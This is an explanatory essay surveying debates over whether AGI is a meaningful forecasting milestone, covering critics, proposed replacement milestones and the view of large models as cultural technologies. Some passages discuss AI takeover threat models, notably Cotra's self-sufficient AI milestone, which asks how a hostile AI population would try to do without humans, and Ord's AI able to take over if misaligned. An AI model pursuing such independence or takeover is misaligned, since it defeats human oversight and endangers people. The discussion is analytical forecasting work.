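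Definitions based on inner workings are hard to check, so researchers have tended to test behaviour instead. The most famous example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Developers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without working as people had hoped. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI could transform society long before it resembled a person in every respect, so a strict version of this definition might be met long after the changes people wanted to predict.

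The remaining definitions are based on behaviour, which in practice usually means benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science to judge whether machines have matched people. Forecasters can settle such a question easily, but developers can train a system for the test, as Chollet objects, without necessarily making it more useful at anything else.

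These arguments don't rule out defining AGI well enough to forecast it. A benchmark would still be a good milestone if reaching a given score reliably preceded some important effect. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has shown this for AGI in general, but they are more open to it in particular fields. In the 2025 guide, they planned to turn their testing project into a system that warns when AI agents cross "capability thresholds" for major effects in a given field. They consider these thresholds necessary for such effects, though not always sufficient.

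The same guide shows a weakness in their position. The *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and they decline to describe it because they think people's choices could lead to very different futures. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". That may be honest, but a view without dated predictions can't be scored as wrong. They do expect AI's effects to take decades, but that can only be checked slowly, and the two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now.

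### Who gains from the term

Other critics focus more on what people gain by talking about AGI than on whether it is a good milestone. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that definitions of the term mostly suit the financial interests of the organisations that claim to be building AGI, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. They point to a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit.

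Hanna and Bender worry most about what people use the promise of AGI to excuse. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also think such promises helped justify a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House passed in 2025. They call claims of AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract, and advise readers to ask what problem the person making such a claim would rather not discuss.

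*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how vagueness could help raise money. Ordinary hype about a product ends in disappointment if the product fails. "Deep hype" makes a promise so large and distant that nobody can check it now, and investors with different hopes can all believe in it. The paper contrasts this with a narrowly defined technology such as insulin, where a failure is harder to explain away. If this is right, dated forecasts with clear resolution criteria are a remedy. Shane Legg's forecast of minimal AGI before 2028 at least has a date by which critics can judge it.

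Togelius mainly objects that people use the term "AGI" carelessly. He calls it lazy because it lets speakers avoid saying which abilities they mean and what those abilities would affect. He calls it misleading because it suggests a single event that divides history into before and after. He says people can argue for such an event, but should do so openly rather than "smuggle" it in with a word. He notes that Legg himself admits the concept is hard to define, which Togelius considers a good reason to give it up.

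In 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors made the related argument that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their field's guiding goal. This is a claim about what scientists should work on, and since a clear goal can still be a poor choice, it could be right even if AGI were easy to recognise.

Narayanan and Kapoor share some of these suspicions. They say that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare that a system is AGI, since their leaders have promised it and their valuations may depend on it. But their main argument is about how technology spreads, and it doesn't depend on whether people who use the term are sincere. They also expect far more from AI than Hanna and Bender, who describe chatbots as programs proficient only at predicting words from other words.

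A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they can't show that it is false. An oil company may profit from a rise in oil prices and still predict it correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor's view also faces a similar accusation. *ai is not normal technology*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Watters (2026) also rejects their label and treats the word "normal" as rhetoric in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education.

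### The exception for recursive self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor have always allowed that recursive self-improvement could prove them wrong. In the May 2025 essay, they accepted that it might be possible, that it could speed up progress in AI methods without limit, and that this might bring some sudden effects even if most of society adopted AI slowly. They wanted early warning of it but pointed out that no definition of AGI provides one, since a system could meet the definition without being close to improving itself, or start improving itself without having met it.

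Their original paper hardly mentioned this exception, recursive self-improvement, which surprised Alexander because he considers it central to the disagreement. They replied in the 2025 guide that the field was nowhere close to it, and that a system which redesigned itself would still face outside obstacles such as clinical trials. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They were also working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of common ground, organised by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They thought it more important for the two sides to support some of the same policies than to share beliefs about the future.

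By July 2026 Narayanan had made the footnote part of the main claim. He told an audience in Seoul that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He then divided talk of AGI into four kinds of progress, none of which implies any other: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. He compared the field to explorers sailing to Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands while they are far away but need separate names as they get close.

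Narayanan also said that he agrees with one reading of the claim that AGI is already here. He thinks today's models are capable enough to transform the economy over the next couple of decades even if they never improve, because people will gradually make them reliable, fit them into existing systems and change the rules that keep them out. This follows from the 2025 argument. If the obstacles lie outside the model, the model may already be good enough, without having become so on any particular day.

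The next month he and Kapoor reported a direct test of whether AI can do AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, add that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. They also admit that two papers are a small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and that their well-known views could have influenced the study.

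AI appears to be speeding up research where a computer can check the answer. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks "at around twice the rate" of the recent past. This fits Narayanan's view, since he had expected faster progress on tasks of this kind, but it also fits the opposing view that the faster progress will soon spread to other tasks. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic removed the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report, just before the company planned to sell shares to the public.

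Recursive self-improvement may turn out to be as vague as AGI. METR noted in July 2026 that some people use the term for any feedback in which a model's abilities lead to better models, while others reserve it for much stronger feedback. Narayanan's own examples range from a program that tries many small changes and keeps those that work to one that replaces the worldwide community of AI researchers. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about the industry, joked that recursive self-improvement is OpenAI's "new AGI". An early warning based on recursive self-improvement will need resolution criteria that specify which kind of feedback counts.

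In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They still say that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities will. But the first question on their research agenda is now how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore still argue that AGI is not a milestone, but they now give much more weight to the main exception to their argument. Their 2025 essay's subtitle makes the broader claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, which is harder to defend now that they want early warning of a capability that might. Their arguments still count against using AGI as that warning.

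## The case for replacing AGI with specific milestones

Forecasters who want early warning of automated AI research need a milestone that is about AI research. Several people who expect AI to change the world drastically apply the same reasoning more widely. They still believe in thresholds, but they want forecasters to drop the word AGI and name the change they expect and the ability that would trigger it.

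### Useful from a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks AGI used to be a good term. In a 2026 essay, she calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when all AI was narrow, "general" intelligence was so far off that it hardly mattered if people meant slightly different things by it.

Toner argues that the best AI systems now meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. One person may use the term for OpenAI's o3 with access to tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a conscious machine that works like a human brain, and all three may believe they are discussing the same thing. Serious people claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

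Her argument depends on jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability. If AI had improved as a student does, from preschool to a doctorate, a system would have met most definitions of AGI at about the same time, and the term's vagueness would have mattered little.

Toner finds two main uses for the term. Some people use it to predict that everything will change at a certain point. She would have them name the trigger and explain why it matters:

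- Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps speeding up.
- AI as adaptable as people could put huge numbers of them out of work for good.
- AI that no longer needed people to supply its power and chips could do without them.
- AI that became conscious would deserve different treatment.

Other people use "AGI" only to mean that AI still has a long way to go. Toner suggests "superintelligence" for that, since it is just as fuzzy but still far enough away to point in a useful direction. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a response on the forum LessWrong, questions whether superintelligence is far away in fields where a computer can check the answers. If it is close in those fields, the word "superintelligence" may soon lose its usefulness in the same way.

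### A vague place can still be real

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares reaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Travellers may be confused about where they are going once they arrive, but that doesn't mean the destination was never real.

The comparison works because San Francisco and San Jose are only about 50 miles apart, so on a drive of roughly 2,900 miles from New York, people bound for either city can share a car for more than 98% of the way. But drivers can see on a map how close the two cities are. Nobody has such a map for AGI, and two definitions of it could turn out to be met many years apart.

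*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a LessWrong post, uses a similar comparison to argue that AGI must be very close because people now disagree about it. In the post's example, friends planning a holiday in New York easily agree to buy plane tickets, and only later argue about which Broadway show to see. A commenter objects that people also disagree about what the second coming of Christ will look like, which doesn't show that it is about to happen. The objection is fair, because people would also disagree about the details of something that was never going to happen.

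Irving's comparison therefore answers critics who think that confusion proves AGI was always meaningless. It doesn't really answer Toner, who thinks the term was useful when AGI was far away. Even if AGI is a real category, forecasters need more specific terms as it gets closer, just as someone who has reached the Bay Area needs a street address.

The philosopher Toby Ord defends the term "AGI" with another comparison in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay. Hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds can't say at which step they will enter the cloud, but they are right to bring ropes for the poor visibility inside it and cameras for the view above. Ord likens AGI to the cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above. He accepts that the terms are less useful near the boundary, so he and Toner differ mainly over whether AI is now so close to that boundary that people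 should stop using "AGI".

### Transformative AI

The oldest proposed replacement, transformative AI, describes AI by its effects. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, when Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority and wanted to assess how many people AI might affect, and how deeply.

He admitted that asking for a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution left a great deal to judgement, and added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways:

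- It could do everything human scientists do, without help, to develop a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main cause of the transition.

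The fixed date of 2016 avoids Togelius's objection that people stop paying for tasks once machines do them cheaply. The definition is also looser than most definitions of AGI. An AI system that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to qualify, even if it lacked most other human abilities. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which was an important part of his case for giving AI high priority.

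It is less clear when a forecaster should say that transformative AI has arrived. Open Philanthropy later said that developments in AI might "lock in" a huge change well before most of it had happened, just as the Industrial Revolution's effects may have been nearly certain by 1810. Narayanan thinks today's models are already capable enough, so he could say that transformative AI is here if the date that counts is when the change becomes nearly certain, while someone who shared his view but waited to see the change would put it decades away. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of the term and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous.

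### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra thinks the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposed a more concrete milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. It includes the AI systems and the physical infrastructure they need, such as chips, power stations and robots. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

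To pass the test, AI systems would first have to keep running, with robots repairing the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. For a while, they might fit more copies on the same chips by making their programs more efficient. Eventually they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from those and build new power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to replace materials that ran out and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

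This milestone depends on deployment. Even if AI could run every power station, it might not count as self-sufficient if people still did the repairs and few suitable robots existed. Cotra sees this as an advantage. As in her debate with Narayanan, she expects rapid adoption within the AI industry, including chipmakers, and doubts that it would lag behind AI's ability to do the work by more than a couple of years. The milestone makes clear her important disagreement with anyone who expects adoption to take decades.

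Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. If AIs killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would destroy themselves too. She doesn't treat self-sufficiency as the deadline for safety measures, because AIs might take control while still relying on people for physical work. But people can learn which early steps to watch for by asking how a hostile system would try to become self-sufficient.

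Nobody can run Cotra's test, because it would require removing all humans to see whether the AIs carry on. Judges would have to infer the answer from how much work people still did and how easily AI could replace them. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common and it isn't clear how much the few remaining human workers matter.

The self-sufficiency milestone is still useful for finding out what people expect. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and she suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that prediction absurd.

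### Stages in automating AI research

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence by what people still have to do in AI research. One milestone is an automated coder, which can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Experiments then take less time to set up, but people still have to choose which ones to run.

That choice requires what the project calls research taste, which covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all the work of AI research, so the company no longer needs human researchers. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence's lead over the best people is twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

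In the model, the process changes at these milestones. Automated coding helps a company develop better research taste, and a superhuman AI researcher might then improve itself without human help. In the project's simulations, superintelligence can follow that researcher within months, but progress sometimes stalls until more computing power is available.

TED-AI is the closest of these to AGI, and the project says it estimates such general abilities only very roughly. The automated coder forecast is better supported by evidence because the model extends METR's time-horizon trend for coding tasks, but the forecasters must still guess how long a horizon would be enough to replace a whole coding staff. They have changed their dates for this milestone more than once. The most recent change was to the date given by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-founder of the AI Futures Project.

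Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has an automated coder. Anthropic claims that Claude wrote 80% of its merged code, but outsiders can't tell from that figure whether the company could manage without the people who direct Claude and check its code.

### AGI with a time attached

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, preferred to treat AGI as a continuous scale. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The AI has no time limit.

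On Ngo's scale, a one-second AGI would be better than experts at recognising objects and answering quick trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would beat them at exams and most office tasks, and a one-month AGI would beat them at supervising large projects and making scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at almost everything, because longer projects can usually be split into parts. He extends the scale to groups of people, and usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

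Richard Ngo defines a t-AGI as a system that beats human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t for each task. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs. METR's time horizon also rates tasks by how long they take humans, but it mainly covers software tasks.

Two tasks can take a person the same time but differ greatly in difficulty for AI. A reader of Ngo's post thought that AI might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month, but that a month of original work on a new kind of laser sensor would always be beyond large language models. Ngo replied that he didn't expect AI to master all month-long tasks at once, but he did expect it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise guess. If he is wrong, no single value of t will describe a system well.

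### How the milestones compare

Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that definitions exist to help people identify important concepts. By that standard, a milestone should help someone make a decision. Karnofsky and Cotra explain what their milestones are for. For each of the other milestones, the table lists a decision that the milestone seems suited to inform.

| Milestone | What someone must observe | Does it depend on deployment? | Decision it informs |
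|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | A change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, or AI able to do work that earned over half of 2016 wages | Yes for the change itself; no for the ability to do the work | How much priority to give AI over other causes |
| Self-sufficient AI | AIs and robots that could maintain and expand their own power and chip supply without people | Yes | Which steps towards a takeover to watch for |
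| Automated coder | AI able to replace an AI company's whole coding staff | No | When to prepare for faster AI research |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI able to do all AI research, with taste equal to the best researcher's | No | When to have safeguards ready for research without people |
| TED-AI | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | When to prepare for AI competition in every expert profession |
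| t-AGI | AI that beats most experts on most tasks of length t | No | How long a piece of work to give AI |

Even a "no" in the table depends on what "able" means. A reader of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* asks when humans first became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. It could also be the Stone Age, if people then had the brains for it and lacked only the right surroundings, or never, since nobody could do it alone in a room with a notepad. Similarly, a forecaster who asks when AI will be able to replace a coding staff must say which tools, computers and colleagues the AI will have.

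### The replacements are vague too

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord replaces AGI with the point when AI causes changes on the scale of civilisation. This might be when AI could take over from humanity if it had goals people didn't intend, when it has made 50% of people permanently unemployable, or when it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He calls this transformative AI, though his threshold differs from Karnofsky's.

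A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* objects that these examples are as vague as AGI. People could argue for years about whether AI "could take over", just as they now argue about AGI, and it is hard to tell a permanently unemployable person from an unemployed one. The commenter expects these milestones to become less useful as AI approaches them, which was Ord's complaint about AGI.

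Ord agrees that his examples are vague and might not happen together, but he knows of no exact definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know how long people have to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals they intend. He considers a more exact question, when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. He would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline for alignment. Forecasters would also spend much of their effort on the last 1% of jobs. People might keep some of those because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with the danger from AI.

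His point can be put as a sum. If T is the date when AI passes an exact test and D is the deadline that matters, then

D = T + L

where L is the gap between them. A better definition makes T easier to judge but gives no information about L, which could be several years and could even be negative.

Ord's reply works for someone planning a career, who never has to prove that the milestone has arrived. It works less well for a forecasting contest or a law that takes effect at the milestone, because someone has to decide whether the milestone has been reached.

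He also combines his examples inconsistently. He introduces them with "or", which suggests that any one of them would be enough, but his own forecast describes AI that could take over if misaligned *and* is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Requiring both changes the forecast date from when the first happens to when the last does.

Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Broad Timelines* disagreed about how far apart those dates might be. One would give each example its own probability curve, because AI with uneven abilities might do most people's jobs for years without being able to take over. Another replied that AI that could cause that much unemployment and double the pace of progress would also do so much AI research that far more powerful systems would soon follow. If the second commenter is right, the dates would be close together and Ord's loose wording would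 do little harm.

Ord himself has since warned about this kind of confusion. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an August 2026 interview, lists "forecasting very different things while using the same words" as a mistake, along with assuming that capabilities will arrive together.

### One warning or several

Replacing AGI with a list could make warnings easier to ignore. Many people have heard of AGI, but few outside the field could define a superhuman AI researcher. A minister who didn't want to act could also point to whichever milestone still looked furthest away. Ord wants a message that non-specialists can follow. In the forum discussion, he suggests telling them that leading forecasters "can't rule out it happening before 2030", which only makes sense if "it" refers to a single event.

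Hurricane warnings show how a list can work better than a single measure. The public knows a hurricane by its category, from one to five, which depends only on wind speed. But water often kills more people than wind, and a storm in a low category can still flood a coast. In 2017 the US National Weather Service began issuing separate warnings for storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. The extra warning is useful because people who receive it know they may need to leave low ground.

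Milestones for AI could work the same way if governments and companies decided beforehand what to do at each one. An AI company might agree to let outside inspectors in once it had an automated coder, well before it had a superhuman AI researcher. But Cotra herself says that self-sufficient AI is too late a milestone for introducing safety measures.

A list of milestones can also leave out the most important danger. Karnofsky kept his definition of transformative AI broad because he thought AI could transform the world in many ways, some of which would not require most human abilities. A broad term can remind people to prepare for changes missing from the list, even if it is too vague to help them decide when to act.

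## Generative AI as a cultural and social technology

Most milestones proposed so far compare AI with human workers, researchers or experts. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think this is the wrong comparison for large models, the systems behind today's chatbots and image generators. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they compare these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Henry Farrell is a political scientist, Alison Gopnik a psychologist who studies how children learn, Cosma Shalizi a statistician and James Evans a sociologist.

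A cultural technology changes how people pass on what they know, as print did. A social technology helps large numbers of people coordinate, as a market does. Farrell and his co-authors think large models do both. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is indirectly using letters written by thousands of earlier applicants, along with the judgement of workers who rated the model's answers.

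On this view, a large model isn't an early AGI, and more data and computing power won't turn it into one. The four accept that some other kind of AI could one day investigate the world as people do, since human brains show that this is possible. But in 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from doing so.

They don't expect large models to matter less as a result, and point out that eighteenth-century advances in printing played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They also distinguish cultural technologies from steam and electricity, which changed culture but didn't themselves carry or organise knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, use electricity as one of their main comparisons for AI.

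The literary scholar Ted Underwood considers this view a more positive response to recent AI than calling the models "parrots". He observes that the progress of the past decade came from models that imitated vast and varied collections of text and images, not from discovering a core of intelligence that made every specific skill possible.

### How a model resembles a price

If frost kills coffee plants in Brazil, the price of coffee rises and a café owner in Oslo buys less of it, without needing to know about the frost. The price compresses events on thousands of farms into one number, but nobody can tell from that number whether frost, a strike or a new tax raised it. Farrell and his co-authors call such summaries lossy, meaning that they leave out details nobody can recover from them. Election results and gross domestic product are also lossy, but still useful.

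A language model compresses text. It gives a probability to any sequence of words by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

During training, developers adjust the model to make the text in their collection as probable as they can. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) describes a prompt as a condition on these probabilities. The answer is a sample of the text likely to follow the prompt.

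Most prompts never occurred in the training text, so the model has to treat similar contexts alike. Shalizi calls this smoothing. If a beekeeper wants a letter applying for a museum job, the model can combine patterns from museum applications with patterns from writing about bees. Smoothing also determines which differences between contexts the model ignores, and this is one reason the model loses information.

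Unlike a price, a model lets people rework recorded information by asking in ordinary language. They can have it shorten a report, turn an argument into a poem or translate between two professions' jargon. But a price can change within seconds, while developers retrain the largest models only at long intervals because of the cost.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, argue that training for good average performance sacrifices accuracy in rare situations. Suppose 99% of cases are common and 1% are rare. The average error is then

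0.99 × (error on common cases) + 0.01 × (error on rare cases)

If 99% of cases are common, reducing the error on them by one percentage point improves the average as much as reducing the error on rare cases by 99 points. A developer with limited resources will therefore work on the common cases. But a large enough model could improve at both, so this doesn't show that a model must be worse than a person at rare cases.

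Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it, because it is now part of a shared intellect. Shalizi thinks large models give people access to stored intellect, including nearly all the formulas and templates of written culture. Farrell has since compared AI with the Homeric songs in an essay for *The Economist*.

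### Imitation and innovation in children

Gopnik's experiments test whether a system can go beyond recorded knowledge. In her account, imitation passes on existing knowledge, while innovation produces new knowledge through contact with the world. Culture needs both, since without discovery people would have nothing worth copying.

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) gave people and models practical problems in which the usual tool was missing. One problem was how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The options were a coffee lid, which is associated with the sleeve but doesn't help; a plant pot, which looks nothing like a sleeve but would protect the hand; and a succulent, which is irrelevant. To test imitation, the researchers also asked which object went best with the usual tool.

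The 42 children, aged three to seven, picked the associated object 88% of the time in the imitation task and the useful object 85% of the time in the innovation task. The 30 adults scored 85% and 96%. Random choice among three objects would give about 33%. The language models, which included GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, did almost as well as people in the imitation task. In the innovation task, they did much worse than the children and tended to choose the lid again.

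To test whether the models failed because they had only text to work with, the researchers asked the image generator DALL-E 2 to draw the solutions. It drew typical tools in use fairly well but couldn't show how the unusual ones would work. This is weak evidence, since a person may know that a plant pot would work and still be unable to draw it in use.

A second set of experiments used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. It may take one blicket or a combination to light it. The machine and the word are both invented, so nobody can solve the puzzle by remembering what other people say about it. Four-year-olds who were free to experiment figured out which objects were blickets. The researchers described the children's tests in words to several language models, which struggled to figure out how the machine worked.

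These results are about models from 2023 or earlier. They supported the fairly careful conclusion that machines "may need more than large scale language and images" to do what a child can.

### The same puzzles on newer models

Gopnik's group has since tested newer models on a version of the blicket puzzle in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026). They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the earlier studies. Each puzzle had four objects. Under an "or" rule, any nexiom switched the machine on by itself, and under an "and" rule all the nexioms had to be present. Each object either was or wasn't a nexiom, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible sets, and the two rules double that to 32 explanations.

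This time the models chose their own tests and saw the results, as did 102 of the adults. The table shows how often each identified both the rule and the exact set of nexioms.

| Who solved the puzzle | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
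| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and her co-authors put more weight on the most successful people, who needed fewer tests. Under the "and" rule, the six "top" participants took an average of 8.5 tests, compared with 10.4 for GPT-5 and 11.2 for all the adults who succeeded. But the researchers picked these six from people who had solved the puzzle perfectly, so they were bound to beat GPT-5 on accuracy.

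In the same experiment, another 102 adults watched someone else's tests instead of running their own. Under the "and" rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who ran their own tests. The 2023 models had also been given a record of other people's tests, so some of their disadvantage in the older comparison may have come from its design.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which language-model agents reliably inferred "or" rules but failed at "and" rules, a bias that adults share and young children don't. The weaker models in the table still show this bias strongly, but GPT-5 barely shows it.

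GPT-5's result doesn't prove that the model can discover new causes in general. Psychologists have published blicket studies for more than two decades, and a model may have learned the best strategy from them even if the objects have a new name. Samiei and her co-authors also didn't test children, and each model's 24 trials consisted of six arrangements run four times each.

The evidence on tools is less settled. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) gives the example of using a key's serrated edge to cut the tape on a box, and reports that current models often fail to transfer knowledge between objects that could serve the same purpose. *CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out such uses from an object's properties under practical constraints. The tasks in both papers are harder than choosing one of three objects, so failing them doesn't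 show that current models would still choose the coffee lid.

Gopnik's original conclusion that imitation alone isn't enough for discovery may still be true, even if large models are no longer mere imitators. GPT-5's developers trained it on more than human text, partly by rewarding it for solving problems, so companies may have started to add what was missing. In that case, the experiments are better evidence of the limits of one training method than of a permanent limit on large models.

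### Forecasting from print and markets

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one they want to predict. Choosing one for AGI is hard because nobody has built a human-level mind before. If large models are cultural and social technologies, forecasters can study several centuries of cases to see what happened to information, institutions and skills, without predicting when AGI will arrive.

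Farrell and his co-authors expect conflict over information between the people who produce it and the companies that distribute it, because each side profits when the other charges less. Digital distribution has already hurt local newspapers and academic journals. Large models could intensify the conflict because they process so much work at once and a few companies own them. However, Farrell and Shalizi think power would be less concentrated if small, cheap models could do much of what large ones do. A forecaster could therefore track how far small models lag behind large ones, or how much AI companies pay publishers.

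Past cases also suggest that people will build new institutions to control the damage. People eventually responded to print with editors, peer review and libel laws, and to markets with deposit insurance and securities regulators. In an account by the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik recalls that early pamphlets were full of rumour and "libelous pornography". She and her co-authors stress that people had to campaign for these institutions.

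Markets and bureaucracies displaced clerks, typists and "computers", the people who did calculations by hand. If models have learned the formulas of written culture, the skill of writing routine documents such as standard contracts, progress reports and application letters should lose value first. The skill of finding out things that aren't yet in any document should hold its value longer. This forecast is about particular skills and could come true whether or not AGI ever arrives.

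The four are less sure whether models will make culture more uniform. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would, while the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought trade would expose people to other ways of life. A model that is most accurate about common cases could have the effect Weber feared, but people could also design models that represent many perspectives and debate each other.

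*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compares 1,739 uses for a brick listed by 240 people with 660 listed by 66 language models from 12 companies and laboratories. It concludes that good human ideas fill areas the models leave empty. If so, a company that replaced its staff's brainstorming with several different models might still miss those ideas.

History is a poor guide to how quickly institutions will respond to generative AI. Gutenberg was printing books in the 1450s, but Britain's first copyright law dates from 1710. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, less than four years after the 1929 stock market crash. These cases show a forecaster that institutions respond, but not whether the response will take years or centuries. Famous examples can also lead forecasters to overestimate the effects of new cultural technologies. Farrell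 and his co-authors mention Wikipedia as a genuinely new cultural technology whose effects may be limited.

Print and markets are also a weak reference class for predicting how fast AI will improve if it comes to automate AI research, because a printing press couldn't design a better press and a market can't write software.

Farrell admits in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that the social sciences aren't nearly ready to map how AI is changing society. Farrell, Gopnik and Evans add in *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart* that the Trump administration has cut federal funding for this research.

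### AI inside a bureaucracy

In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi give the fullest account of how the approach works in practice. They ask what any summary that people use to run a society leaves out, and who gains from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders began sorting wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good wheat into poor wheat for the whole lot to earn the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system worked against them.

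They expect similar disputes when governments use AI. Chinese leaders have long judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and the officials have responded by manipulating the figures. If the leaders turn to AI-written assessments, officials may fill their documents with whatever makes the model rate them well. In the US armed forces, a model could translate between the branches' jargons and prevent serious misunderstandings. But some of those differences in language reflect real differences in how the branches operate, and a smooth translation could hide them until something went wrong.

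Many people who expect AGI imagine it will remove such problems by carrying out a leader's orders exactly. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of the jobs would have to go anyway. This is only one conversation, but it shows that people can use a predicted date for AGI to justify decisions before anyone can check the prediction.

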